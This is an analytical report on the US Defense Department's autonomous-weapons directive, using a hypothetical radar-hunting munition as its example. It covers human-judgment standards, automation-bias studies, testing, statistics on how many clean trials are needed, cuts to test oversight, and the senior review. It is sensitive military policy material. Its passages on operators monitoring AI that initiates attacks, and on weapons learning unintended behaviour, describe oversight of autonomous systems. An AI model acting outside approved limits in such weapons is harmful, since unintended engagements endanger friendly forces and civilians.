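- new technology could soon make a fixed standard obsolete
- autonomous functions can improve people's control over the effects of force, as when a missile homes in on the target its operator chose

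The US delegation took a similar position in 2025, when a background paper for the Geneva talks used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The delegation replied that the term was new and was not a requirement of the law of war, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. It also said that countries understood such terms differently, and that combining them would allow even more interpretations.

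"Appropriate" is no more precise than "meaningful", but Human Rights Watch's review doesn't specify how much control would be meaningful either. The directive at least partly answers who decides what is appropriate. The services must design for appropriate judgment, and for weapons that need senior review, three officials must verify that they have done so. The directive is much less clear about what those officials should look for.

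The two standards may also overlap more than the argument implies. An operator who approves every recommendation by reflex fails the American standard because he exercises no judgment. He would presumably fail the control standard too, since Human Rights Watch counts judgment as part of control.

The two standards differ on weapons like the radar-hunting munition. Its commander may have thought carefully about the area, the time and the library, but nobody can stop it after launch. It can still meet the American standard if the decisions before launch were good enough. Under Human Rights Watch's standard, the lack of any way to intervene would count heavily against the weapon.

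The munition could be defended by comparing it to an artillery shell, which can't be recalled either, but a gun crew know where their shell should land, while the people who launch the munition don't know what it will attack. US officials made a similar comparison in 2018, but for an autonomous weapon confined to an area that was itself a military target, such as an enemy headquarters. The comparison is weaker over open sea, where friendly and civilian ships may also be present.

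Human Rights Watch therefore has a good case that "appropriate" needs a fuller definition, at least for weapons nobody can stop. Requiring human control during every attack would be harder to defend, because it could rule out the fast defensive weapons that even Human Rights Watch's review treats as a possibly legitimate exception.

### How people respond to automated advice

Both standards assume that a person given the chance to exercise judgment will often do so. Researchers have studied two ways this can go wrong. **Automation bias** is relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and **algorithm aversion** is rejecting its advice despite evidence that the advice is good.

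Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz's Pentagon office rewrote the directive.) Participants identified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which the aircraft's features were partly or fully hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds to answer.

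In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. But the advice would have contradicted their first answer only about half the time, so if they rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they switched in nearly half of the rounds where it disagreed with them.

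Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more trusting of it. The researchers combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index of AI background. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by about 1.7 points.

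These figures don't directly measure bad judgment, since some people switched from a wrong answer to a right one. Many participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, because the average score in five practice rounds was 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have given 2.5.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested people more like the future users of these weapons. In May 2025, the study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

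The cadets changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the public did. The paper's summary statistics give rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, while its discussion gives 6.5% and 11.6%. The paper doesn't reconcile these figures, but the relative difference is similar in both pairs. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to distorted judgment and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. They suggest training may be the reason but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

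The gap has other possible explanations. The cadets were volunteers, more of them studied technical subjects, and they took the survey three years after the public did. They were also better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. Skill may not explain much of the gap, because in the earlier survey each extra correct practice round was associated with only about one percentage point less switching, though five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

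The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser supposedly was. In the lower set of figures, they switched in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The difference was negligible for the matched public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, and it does suggest that trained people use information about a system's reliability.

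But the cadets couldn't tell from the description whether the advice was right, because the researchers had randomized that separately. The cadets were trusting a claim about testing, which is sensible if the claim is accurate. Because operators rely on such claims, training them can't make up for problems that a weapon's testing missed.

Neither experiment reproduced a long watch with a weapon that nearly always works; the advice participants received was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Operators of a reliable weapon might well defer to it more than the participants deferred to the advice. Horowitz and Kahn point out that Patriot crews in 2003 followed an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

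Before a service fields a weapon, senior officials must verify that its interfaces and training have been shown to allow appropriate human judgment. The service could test this by giving trained crews occasional wrong recommendations in realistic exercises and counting how many they accept. The directive doesn't prescribe such a test, but the results would be better evidence of judgment than training attendance records.

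### AI that initiates and people who monitor

These findings are more pressing since the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine in April 2026 that envisions AI initiating actions while people monitor it. Officials did not publish the doctrine, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. Under current practice, as the doctrine describes it, a human in the loop initiates actions. According to a new chapter on the future, the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

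The doctrine also cautions forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and it keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't flatly contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the new chapter describes a possible future. But the official promised more than the directive requires. The example weapon could meet that standard if the critical decision is the launch, but not if every attack is a critical decision, since nobody approves its attacks. The official's statement isn't a rule, and it doesn't make clear which meaning the Department intends.

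What the AI initiates also matters. If it only directs a camera toward a suspicious vehicle, an operator can still select the target. But a weapon is autonomous under the directive if its AI begins an attack that goes ahead unless somebody objects, even if a person is watching throughout.

Monitoring an attack is also a different task from approving one. Researchers distinguish between acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the system raised no alarm. The aircraft experiments tested how people respond to advice on a screen. A person monitoring an AI that initiates attacks would have to notice an error without being alerted to it and stop the attack in time.

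## Testing a weapon against unintended engagements

Anyone who monitors a weapon, or launches one that can't be called back, needs to know how often it attacks the wrong target. Until the weapon has been used in combat, the best evidence comes from testing. The directive requires testing, together with training and doctrine, to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated, stay within its limits and be robust enough to minimize failures, but it gives no figure for how much confidence is sufficient.

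Section 3 of the 2023 text sets out the testing in a single page. The Department of Defense applies this testing to every weapon the directive covers, regardless of the weapon's acquisition route or whether the Pentagon's central test offices oversee the program.

### What Section 3 requires before fielding

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software but defines neither term. **Verification** checks that a system meets its specification, and **validation** checks that it meets its users' need. The specification for the radar-hunting munition might require its receiver to tell apart two radars with slightly different pulses. Engineers can verify this by feeding the receiver both signals. To validate the munition, they have to find out whether it attacks the radars that commanders want to attack.

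The whole weapon then needs realistic developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building the weapon, and helps them measure its performance and fix it. In operational testing, ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. Operational testing is meant to show whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the advocacy group POGO.

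Under the directive, test conditions are realistic only if they include "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. Testers playing the enemy should switch the radar off, set up decoys and imitate other signals, because a test in which the radar keeps transmitting would not meet this standard. They should also get another turn after seeing how the munition responded, so that they can adapt their tactics.

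Testing must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody programmed but arises when parts of a system interact. Suppose the munition has one rule for correcting its course in wind and another for turning toward faint signals to receive them better. Each works well alone, but in a strong wind, a string of faint signals might lead the munition out of its patrol area. Testers can't list such behavior in advance, but they can run the complete weapon in many different conditions and look for anything unexpected.

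Cyber testing must be repeated because the software and the attackers' methods keep changing. *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational tests of cybersecurity to include representative users and a representative environment, which may extend to other systems that exchange information with the weapon. For the munition, that would include the computer that loads its library. An intruder who altered the library could redirect the weapon without changing its code. Jamison (2026) reported in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that the Department has since issued a separate manual on cyber testing during development.

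For weapons that use AI, testing must show that the AI is robust "according to design requirements". This condition can be weak. If the requirements mention only desert, an AI that recognizes tanks in the desert meets them, however badly it does in snow. The directive partly makes up for this elsewhere by requiring the services to design AI to be resilient in real-world settings and against spoofing.

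Testers must also confirm that they can quickly reprogram an AI weapon's autonomy algorithms using new data. This tests how fast the Department can repair the weapon, not how often it goes wrong.

### Why a small change can mean testing the whole weapon again

Software changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing need further testing to ensure that they haven't degraded critical safety features. The glossary defines two terms used in deciding how much testing is needed. An **operating state** is "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". A **state transition matrix** describes the system's ability to move from one operating state to another.

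The munition might have four operating states: flying to its patrol area (transit), searching, attacking and ditching. Its matrix could look like this:

| From | To transit | To search | To attack | To ditch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transit | – | Yes, on reaching the area | No | Yes, if it loses its position |
| Search | No | – | Yes, if a signal matches the library | Yes, when time runs out |
| Attack | No | No | – | No |
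| Ditch | No | No | No | – |

The munition cannot switch directly from transit to attack, which is an important safety feature because it stops the munition from attacking anything on the way to its area.

Suppose enemy crews learn to switch off their radars when a munition approaches. The original munition dives on the place where it last detected the signal. A software update lets it break off the dive and go back to searching, which changes one "no" in the matrix to "yes". The new code may be only a few lines long, and the designers can test it by switching off a radar during a dive.

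However, the munition can now begin a search in circumstances that no earlier test covered. The dive may have carried it outside its patrol area. If the software checks the boundary only when the munition arrives from transit, the munition could then search and attack outside the area its commander approved. Nobody changed the search code or the boundary check, and both passed their original tests.

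For this reason, Section 3 says that changes to the matrix "may require whole system follow-on operational" testing. A new or revised operating state needs additional testing tailored to it. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior official for operational testing, decides what these rules require in each case.

The rules suit a munition with four states better than they suit a more complicated weapon. Even the munition would have 16 states, with 240 possible transitions between them, if each state also recorded whether its position is reliable and whether its receiver is working properly.

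If engineers retrain a machine learning model that recognizes radar signals, the munition still has the same four states and can still go from search to attack, but different signals may now trigger the attack. Retraining would change a matrix that records how likely each transition is, but not one that records only which transitions are possible. The definition seems to allow either kind, so a service could retrain the model and argue that it didn't have to test the whole weapon again. It would still have to do some testing, because Section 3 covers "any further changes to the system".

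It is also unclear whether a new entry in the library counts as a change to the system. Intelligence staff might update the library before every mission, and nobody could run a full operational test each time. A sensible compromise would be to automatically test the software against recordings of known friendly and civilian radars whenever the library changes. Section 3 already calls for automated testing tools whenever feasible.

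### Monitoring after fielding

A weapon can become less safe without any change to its software, for example when a friendly navy buys a radar that matches an entry in the weapon's target library. The directive therefore requires the service that owns the weapon to provide for monitoring to identify when a change in the weapon's design or operational environment calls for more testing. The service must coordinate this monitoring with the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the operational test director.

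Section 3 sets no interval for these checks and does not expressly require a service to stop using the weapon until the new testing is complete. But commanders must use weapons in ways consistent with their testing, which would give a cautious commander grounds to wait.

There is some evidence that programs neglect monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on ten Pentagon projects that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Three of the ten officials it surveyed didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

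The ten projects were a small sample from more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The auditors also compared them with a 2021 memo on responsible AI, not with the directive. Still, it is better to settle the question early, because monitoring depends on recorders and data links that designers have to build in.

### Who sets the standards, and what later guidance adds

The directive divides responsibility for testing among several offices:

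- The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability.
- The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for operational testing and for collecting data after fielding. The director also judges whether weapons under the office's oversight have met the standards for testing.
- The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing AI.
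- The services and defense agencies carry out the testing.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) contains the most detailed later rules. This manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems took effect on 9 December 2024 and cites the directive as part of its authority.

The manual requires testers to keep an independent set of test data and never share it with the developers. A model can score well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything it can apply to new ones. The independent set must include examples unlike the training data and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs.

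Testers must evaluate the AI as part of the complete weapon and together with its users. They must assess how well users can predict what the system will do, and whether users can recognize and react to unexpected behavior in time to prevent a bad outcome. This assessment partly serves as the test of human judgment that the directive doesn't prescribe. Testers must also try to defeat the AI, for instance by tampering with the data it learns from (data poisoning).

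The manual calls for timely detection of **data drift** after a system is fielded. Data drift happens when the data a system receives gradually stop resembling the data it learned from. Program managers must decide in advance what will trigger new testing, and test organizations must support safeguards such as the ability to revert to an earlier software version.

The manual excludes reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding good results), generative AI and other advanced types of AI until testing procedures for them mature. A weapon that used them would still have to meet Section 3, but its testers would not have the manual's procedures to follow, so the Department's requirements are least detailed for some of the systems that are hardest to test.

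The Department of Defense also published two guidebooks, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and, in September, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Instructions and manuals set requirements for testers, and guidebooks explain how to meet them, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information center.

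The September guidebook reprints Section 3's requirements and acknowledges that they are hard to meet. It warns that requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable, and recommends that testers join a program while people are still writing its requirements. It does not claim that its methods guarantee success.

### How many clean trials are enough

Neither the directive nor the manual sets a number of trials, but basic probability gives a rough idea of how many are needed. Suppose a fraction *p* of a weapon's engagements are unintended. The chance of no unintended engagement is 1 − *p* in one trial and (1 − *p*)ⁿ in *n* independent trials.

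A weapon that gets 1 engagement in 100 wrong has a 0.99²⁹⁹ chance, or just under 5%, of completing 299 trials without an error. Testers who see 299 error-free trials can therefore rule out an error rate above 1 in 100 with 95% confidence.

In general, testers need enough trials to make (1 − *p*)ⁿ no more than 0.05. For small error rates, this works out at roughly three divided by the rate:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Unintended engagements expected in 5,000 at that rate |
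|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 500 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 50 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 0.5 |

A weapon that passes may have a much lower rate of unintended engagements than the rates its testers have ruled out. But even 2,995 trials without an unintended engagement would not rule out about five in a war with 5,000 engagements. Thirty clean live shots, which might be a generous allowance for an expensive missile, would rule out only rates above about 1 in 10.

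If testers see one unintended engagement, the number of trials they need to rule out a rate above 1 in 100 rises to 473. In practice, engineers would try to fix the cause, and the testers would then be testing a different weapon. Strictly, they should start counting again from zero, which is a large part of why retesting after software changes is so expensive.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are a fair sample of the engagements the weapon will face in war. If the munition attacks the same radar 299 times on the same range in good weather, testers learn much less about how it would perform against other targets or in other conditions. The September guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions could combine into billions or trillions of situations. A fair sample is even harder to get because an enemy will look for situations in which the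 weapon fails and create them on purpose.

Suppose a friendly ship with a matching radar appears in 1 mission in 1,000, and the munition attacks it every time. Over 299 realistic missions, testers would have only about a one in four chance of encountering the ship. A tester who suspected the problem could find it in one trial by putting a matching friendly radar on the range. A few well-chosen trials are much better for finding errors that somebody has thought of, so large numbers of trials are most useful for finding the rest.

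The scorers also have to recognize the error. If they count an attack on any radar in the library as a success, they will record the attack on the friendly ship as a hit, and more trials would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

These assumptions are even less reliable for systems that learn. The September guidebook describes a self-driving vehicle that might stop at anything in a certain shade of red because its vision software had learned to identify stop signs mainly by color. It could pass every test in which the only red objects were stop signs. The guidebook also considers vehicles that keep learning after deployment. One that got stuck on fallen branches might teach itself to avoid all brown surfaces, and its earlier test results would then no longer show how it behaves.

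Measuring the AI model by itself isn't enough. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautioned that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its performance in operations. A model might label nearly every picture in a test set correctly but do much worse when an enemy controls its inputs.

### What simulation and quick updates can replace

There is a good case for relying on relatively few live trials. The September guidebook describes simulations that run faster than real time and test an autonomous system's performance over "trillions of scenarios". By comparison, 2,995 trials is a very small number. A simulation can also put friendly ships and civilians in the weapon's path without endangering anyone. For the radar-hunting munition, testers could connect the real software to a signal generator and simulate only the outside world.

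But a simulation measures only how often the simulated weapon goes wrong. If the programmers left out the way the sea reflects radar signals, the simulation will miss any failures those reflections cause, however many times it is run. Live trials are still necessary to check whether the simulation predicts what the real weapon does, although this may take far fewer than 2,995 of them.

This reasoning is more convincing for a munition's flight than for its use of machine learning, because engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to predict it. The September guidebook warns that there may be no physics model that consistently predicts what a learned component will do, and that realistic data on foreign adversaries are hard to obtain. It concludes that no single method can produce enough evidence. The Department also requires officials to accredit each simulation for its specific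 use.

Quick updates could reduce the harm from errors that testing misses. If the Department found the cause of the first unintended engagement and corrected it in every weapon within days, the number expected in 5,000 engagements might fall from five to one or two. Section 3's test of rapid reprogramming supports this approach.

Correcting the weapon through updates works only if somebody finds out what went wrong. The example weapon destroys itself when it attacks, so unless it transmits data first, its owners might learn that it attacked a friendly ship from that ship's navy. Each update also needs its own testing, and a rushed correction could introduce a new error into every weapon at once.

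Independent bodies have mostly pressed the Department to make testing faster and more continuous. In December 2025 GAO recommended iterative testing with regular user input and digital twins, virtual copies of a weapon that engineers update with data from the real one. The Department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. CNAS wants the Department to adapt its test safety rules to AI-enabled and autonomous systems, since a crash during testing poses a different risk to human life when nobody is on board. That could make live trials easier to arrange, and 299 of them may be feasible for a cheap drone.

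The Pentagon now also intends to learn from combat. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, an October 2026 letter about Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's program to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems it expands. Combat is the most realistic test, but any unintended engagements during it have real consequences. It also can't replace testing beforehand, because the directive counts putting a prototype into operational use as fielding it, which isn't the case for exercises and experiments.

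### The office that checks the testing

The services test their own weapons, and a service that has spent years on a weapon has reason to want it to pass. Congress therefore created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 as an independent check. The decision followed scandals over the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, according to an August 2026 letter from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

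In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), also drawing on GAO's work, gives a starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled. By January 2026 the office had lost about half its posts if it started with 89, or nearly two-thirds if it started with 126.

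The number of programs it oversaw fell by about a third, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Officials removed some programs because the Department had canceled or merged them, and others because they decided oversight was no longer necessary.

Staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they now had more programs to cover, including some in fields they didn't know well. They thought this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. According to Breaking Defense, the fields in which the office lost expertise include electronic warfare, which someone checking the tests of a radar-hunting munition would need to understand.

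Hegseth said the cuts removed redundant work and estimated that they would save $300 million a year. Former officials told Defense One (*Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*, 2025) that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer. The services must still test their weapons. GAO's account of the effects also relies heavily on employees who have an interest in the size of their office, though the staffing figures make their complaints easy to believe.

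The office may also miss new autonomous weapons developed through the Department's "middle tier" of acquisition. This route is meant for rapid prototyping and fielding, and it falls outside the office's formal mandate, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts. Some of its staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

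The directive doesn't allow this for autonomous weapons, since Section 3 applies to every acquisition route. But the operational test director only has to evaluate the testing of weapons under the office's oversight. If a drone acquired through the middle-tier route is exempt from senior review, a service could field it without any tester outside the service having evaluated its operational tests.

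The results have also become harder for the public to check. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website, according to the letter from members of Congress. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into a detailed map of weaknesses in American weapons, according to Lebanon24's *البنتاغون يحجب تقارير اختبار الأسلحة*, which summarizes an article in Responsible Statecraft. A defense official said authorized people could still read the reports on a secure network. The concern is reasonable, but the reports were one of the few ways for anyone outside the government to learn that a weapon had done badly in its tests.

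## Passing the senior review

The senior officials who review autonomous weapons depend on test results, some of which the public can no longer read. They review each weapon twice. The first review comes before formal development, when most testing has yet to be done, so they examine a design and a set of plans. By the second review, before fielding, they should have evidence of how the weapon behaves.

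### Three officials, twice

Three officials must approve the weapon at each stage. The Department of Defense changed the reviewers in the 2023 text:

| Stage | Reviewers in the 2012 text | Reviewers in the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology, and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Research and Engineering; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
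| Before fielding | The same three | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The main reason for the change was that in 2018 the Pentagon split its acquisition and technology office in two, which left the directive naming a position that no longer existed. In the interim, either of the two new under secretaries could take that official's place in the review (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Under the 2023 text, the technology official reviews the design and the acquisition official reviews the finished weapon. The technology official may therefore be absent from the second review after asking hard questions in the first, although the other two reviewers should remember those questions.

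Any one of the three can stop a weapon by withholding approval. The directive provides no vote or appeal if they disagree, though the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

The 2012 text did not define "formal development" or "fielding", but the 2023 text defines both. Formal development of a major program begins at Milestone B, the decision that starts full-scale engineering work. For smaller programs, it begins after the preliminary design review at the end of the technology maturation phase. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, regardless of how the Department acquired it.

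Work before formal development needs no senior approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive does not cover science and technology work, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons*. The article named the Navy's Sea Hunter uncrewed ship among the programs still at that stage. A service can therefore build and test an autonomous prototype before seeking approval. The reviewers then have something concrete to examine, but the service has already spent money on one design and may be reluctant to change it.

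### What they verify before formal development

The 2012 text listed five points for the officials to "ensure" before development, while the 2023 text lists seven for them to "verify". The 2023 text doesn't specify what evidence they should accept, so the right-hand column below gives examples of evidence a careful reviewer might ask for.

| Point to verify | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|
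| The design allows appropriate human judgment in the way people plan to use the weapon | An account of who decides what and when, and trials with crews on a mock-up |
| The weapon keeps to limits of time, area and other conditions, or else stops or asks an operator | The design of the timer and boundary check, including what happens if the weapon loses its position |
| The design and the planned use account for risks to non-targets | A list of things the weapon could mistake for a target, with a safeguard for each |
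| Safety, anti-tamper and cybersecurity features minimize failures | An analysis of what could fail, how likely that is and how much harm it would do |
| Testing plans are strict enough for the harm an unintended engagement could do | A plan that states the number of trials, the enemy's tactics and the pass mark |
| Any AI has plans for following the Department's ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | Records of where the training data came from, and a design for disengaging the system |
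| Lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review | A written opinion on the weapon and its planned use |

The point about non-targets is new. It is the only point on either list that mentions the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic", the rules that determine what counts as a target and when to attack it. Scharre calls this an important addition, because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target.

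The officials judge the design and the planned use together, so careful use can make up for a crude targeting rule. A munition that can't tell a friendly radar from an enemy one might be acceptable if forces use it only where no friendly radar could be. This approach is sensible, but the approval is sound only if commanders keep to the plan.

### What they verify before fielding

The list for the second review also has seven points, up from six in 2012.

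| Point to verify | Evidence that could satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment and careful, lawful use | Results of exercises in which ordinary crews sometimes received misleading information |
| Safety and cyber protections are in place, along with monitoring for changes in environment, data inputs and use | Inspection and cyber test reports, and a named office with a budget for the monitoring |
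| Testing has assessed performance under realistic conditions and demonstrated fast reprogramming | Full test reports, including the misses, and a timed correction of a planted error |
| Training and doctrine are available, regularly reviewed and in use | Review dates, and checks of whether commanders can predict what the weapon will do |
| Trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off | Trials with trained crews who had no part in the design |
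| The use of any AI will follow the ethical principles and responsible AI strategy | Results for each principle, such as a successful emergency shutdown |
| Lawyers have completed the full legal review | A final opinion that takes the test results into account |

The second list mostly requires demonstrations, while the first requires designs and plans. The second list also covers the people using the weapon in more detail, with separate points on judgment, training and controls. The requirements for monitoring and fast reprogramming are new since 2012.

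The second list doesn't repeat the points about time and area limits or risks to non-targets. The drafters may have assumed that the first review would settle both, and realistic tests could still expose a problem, but a design can change during years of development. Paragraph 4.1 says that a weapon the Department will develop and then field needs both reviews, which suggests that a weapon it buys ready-made, such as a foreign one, might need only the second. In that case, no point on the list would expressly require anyone to examine the weapon's engagement logic.

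The testing point is also weaker than it appears, because it requires that testing "assess" the weapon's performance but sets no pass mark. On a literal reading, a weapon could satisfy it by being tested thoroughly, even if it performed badly. The officials would probably not approve such a weapon, and they can refuse it for reasons outside the lists, since the directive never obliges them to approve a weapon that satisfies every point. They therefore decide how well a weapon has to perform.

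### When a modified weapon needs a new review

An approval covers later versions of a weapon only if they stay within its scope. The 2023 text requires a new review, at both stages, for a modified version that differs substantially in any of five respects. For the radar-hunting munition, examples might be:

- **algorithms:** replacing the stored library with a neural network that recognizes unfamiliar radars
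- **missions:** patrolling a border for months, when the officials approved the munition for clearing a path for one air raid
- **operating environments:** moving from empty desert to a busy strait
- **target sets:** adding ships' radars to a library of land-based ones
- **expected countermeasures:** preparing for an enemy who has begun to use decoys that copy radar signals

Scharre considers this rule especially important. The 2012 text had nothing so specific, so a service could have argued that an approval covered a weapon through any number of upgrades.

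The difference must be large enough to put the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved", so the wording of the original approval matters. If the officials approved the munition for use against "enemy air defenses", a service could add many radars to its targets without another review. If they approved it against four named models on land, the service would at least have to consider whether adding a fifth requires one. Reviewers who are unsure about a weapon can therefore approve it narrowly and review it again when the service wants to use it more broadly.

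The directive doesn't specify who decides whether a difference is substantial. The service would presumably make the first judgment, and it has an interest in avoiding another review. The judgment is harder for a machine learning system, because engineers may retrain it every few weeks. Each retraining changes the algorithm a little, and twenty of them could add up to a substantially different weapon even if no single one made a substantial difference. Comparing each version with the one the officials approved, rather than only with the previous version, would catch this.

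The rule also applies only to modified versions. If a munition stays the same but the enemy starts using decoys, or a commander sends it to a different sea, the change may call for more testing but doesn't clearly require a new review. Commanders must use weapons consistently with their design and testing, which offers some protection, but the three officials might never learn of the change.

### The working group

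Three officials this senior can't personally go through test data for every weapon, so the 2023 text created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support them. The Under Secretary for Policy chooses its chair and approves its charter. Its other members represent:

- the two under secretaries who take turns on the review
- the Department's General Counsel
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer
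- the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation
- the Joint Staff's offices for strategy, communications and force structure, and the Chairman's lawyer

Every member must be a federal employee or a service member on active duty, which excludes contractors and outside experts.

The group helps the senior officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests" during a review. It also advises the services, Special Operations Command and defense agencies, when they ask, on whether a weapon needs review and on problems that the review might raise. Horowitz described it as essentially "a clearing house" for people with such questions, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

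As Scharre points out, the group makes no decisions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who probably knows most about how good a weapon's tests were, has a representative in the group but no say in the approval. Some accounts make the group sound more powerful than it is. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that it oversees the review process and ensures that weapons comply with the directive.

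The group's advice could still make a large difference, because a service that consults it early could fix a problem while the design is easy to change. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the group seemed useful because the issues are complex, technical and often vary with context, though much depends on who sits on it. Consultation is voluntary, however, so a service can avoid advice it doesn't want to hear.

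### Taking the example weapon through both reviews

Suppose the Army proposes the example weapon for formal development. The time limit and patrol area are easy to approve, because the munition ditches when its time runs out or it loses track of its position. The point about AI doesn't apply, since the munition only compares signals with a stored library.

A reviewer could reasonably refuse approval on the grounds that the munition allows too little human judgment, since nobody can call it off after launch if a ceasefire begins or a friendly unit enters the area. The Army could reply that an enemy would jam any link, that commanders make the necessary decisions before launch, and that patrols are short. This reply is weaker for longer patrols. The officials might accept a 20-minute patrol but reject a nine-hour one, or ask for a receiver that can pick up a recall signal when there is no jamming.

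The munition's engagement logic gives the reviewers a stronger reason to refuse. The munition could attack friendly or civilian radars that match its library, and if the Army relies only on commanders being careful to prevent this, it hasn't accounted for the risk to non-targets. The launcher's software could instead compare the library with the radars of nearby friendly units and civilian traffic, and block the launch if any match. The reviewers should also reject a test plan that doesn't put a matching friendly radar on the range.

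Suppose the Army makes these changes, and the officials approve the munition for use over land. Four years later it returns for the fielding review after 30 live shots without an error, which rule out only error rates above about 1 in 10. Under the directive, a reviewer could accept that evidence if thousands of simulated flights agreed with the live ones, or refuse and ask for more shots.

The reviewers might also refuse approval because monitoring is inadequate. The Army may have a good system for reporting faulty receivers but nobody assigned to notice when an ally buys a type of radar listed in the munition's library. The reviewers might also ask the Army to delete one library entry from every munition in a unit and time how long it takes.

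If the Navy then wanted a version that could attack ships, both the environment and the targets would be new, so that version would need its own reviews, starting with the one before formal development.

### The public record

The Department has not published a decision on any real weapon. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review."

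Breaking Defense gave two possible explanations, that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Deputy Secretary had granted waivers. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's primer supports the first, stating that no weapon had gone through the review because the United States was not developing such weapons. Some programs may also have needed review without anyone noticing, since the acquisition process didn't yet require anyone to check.

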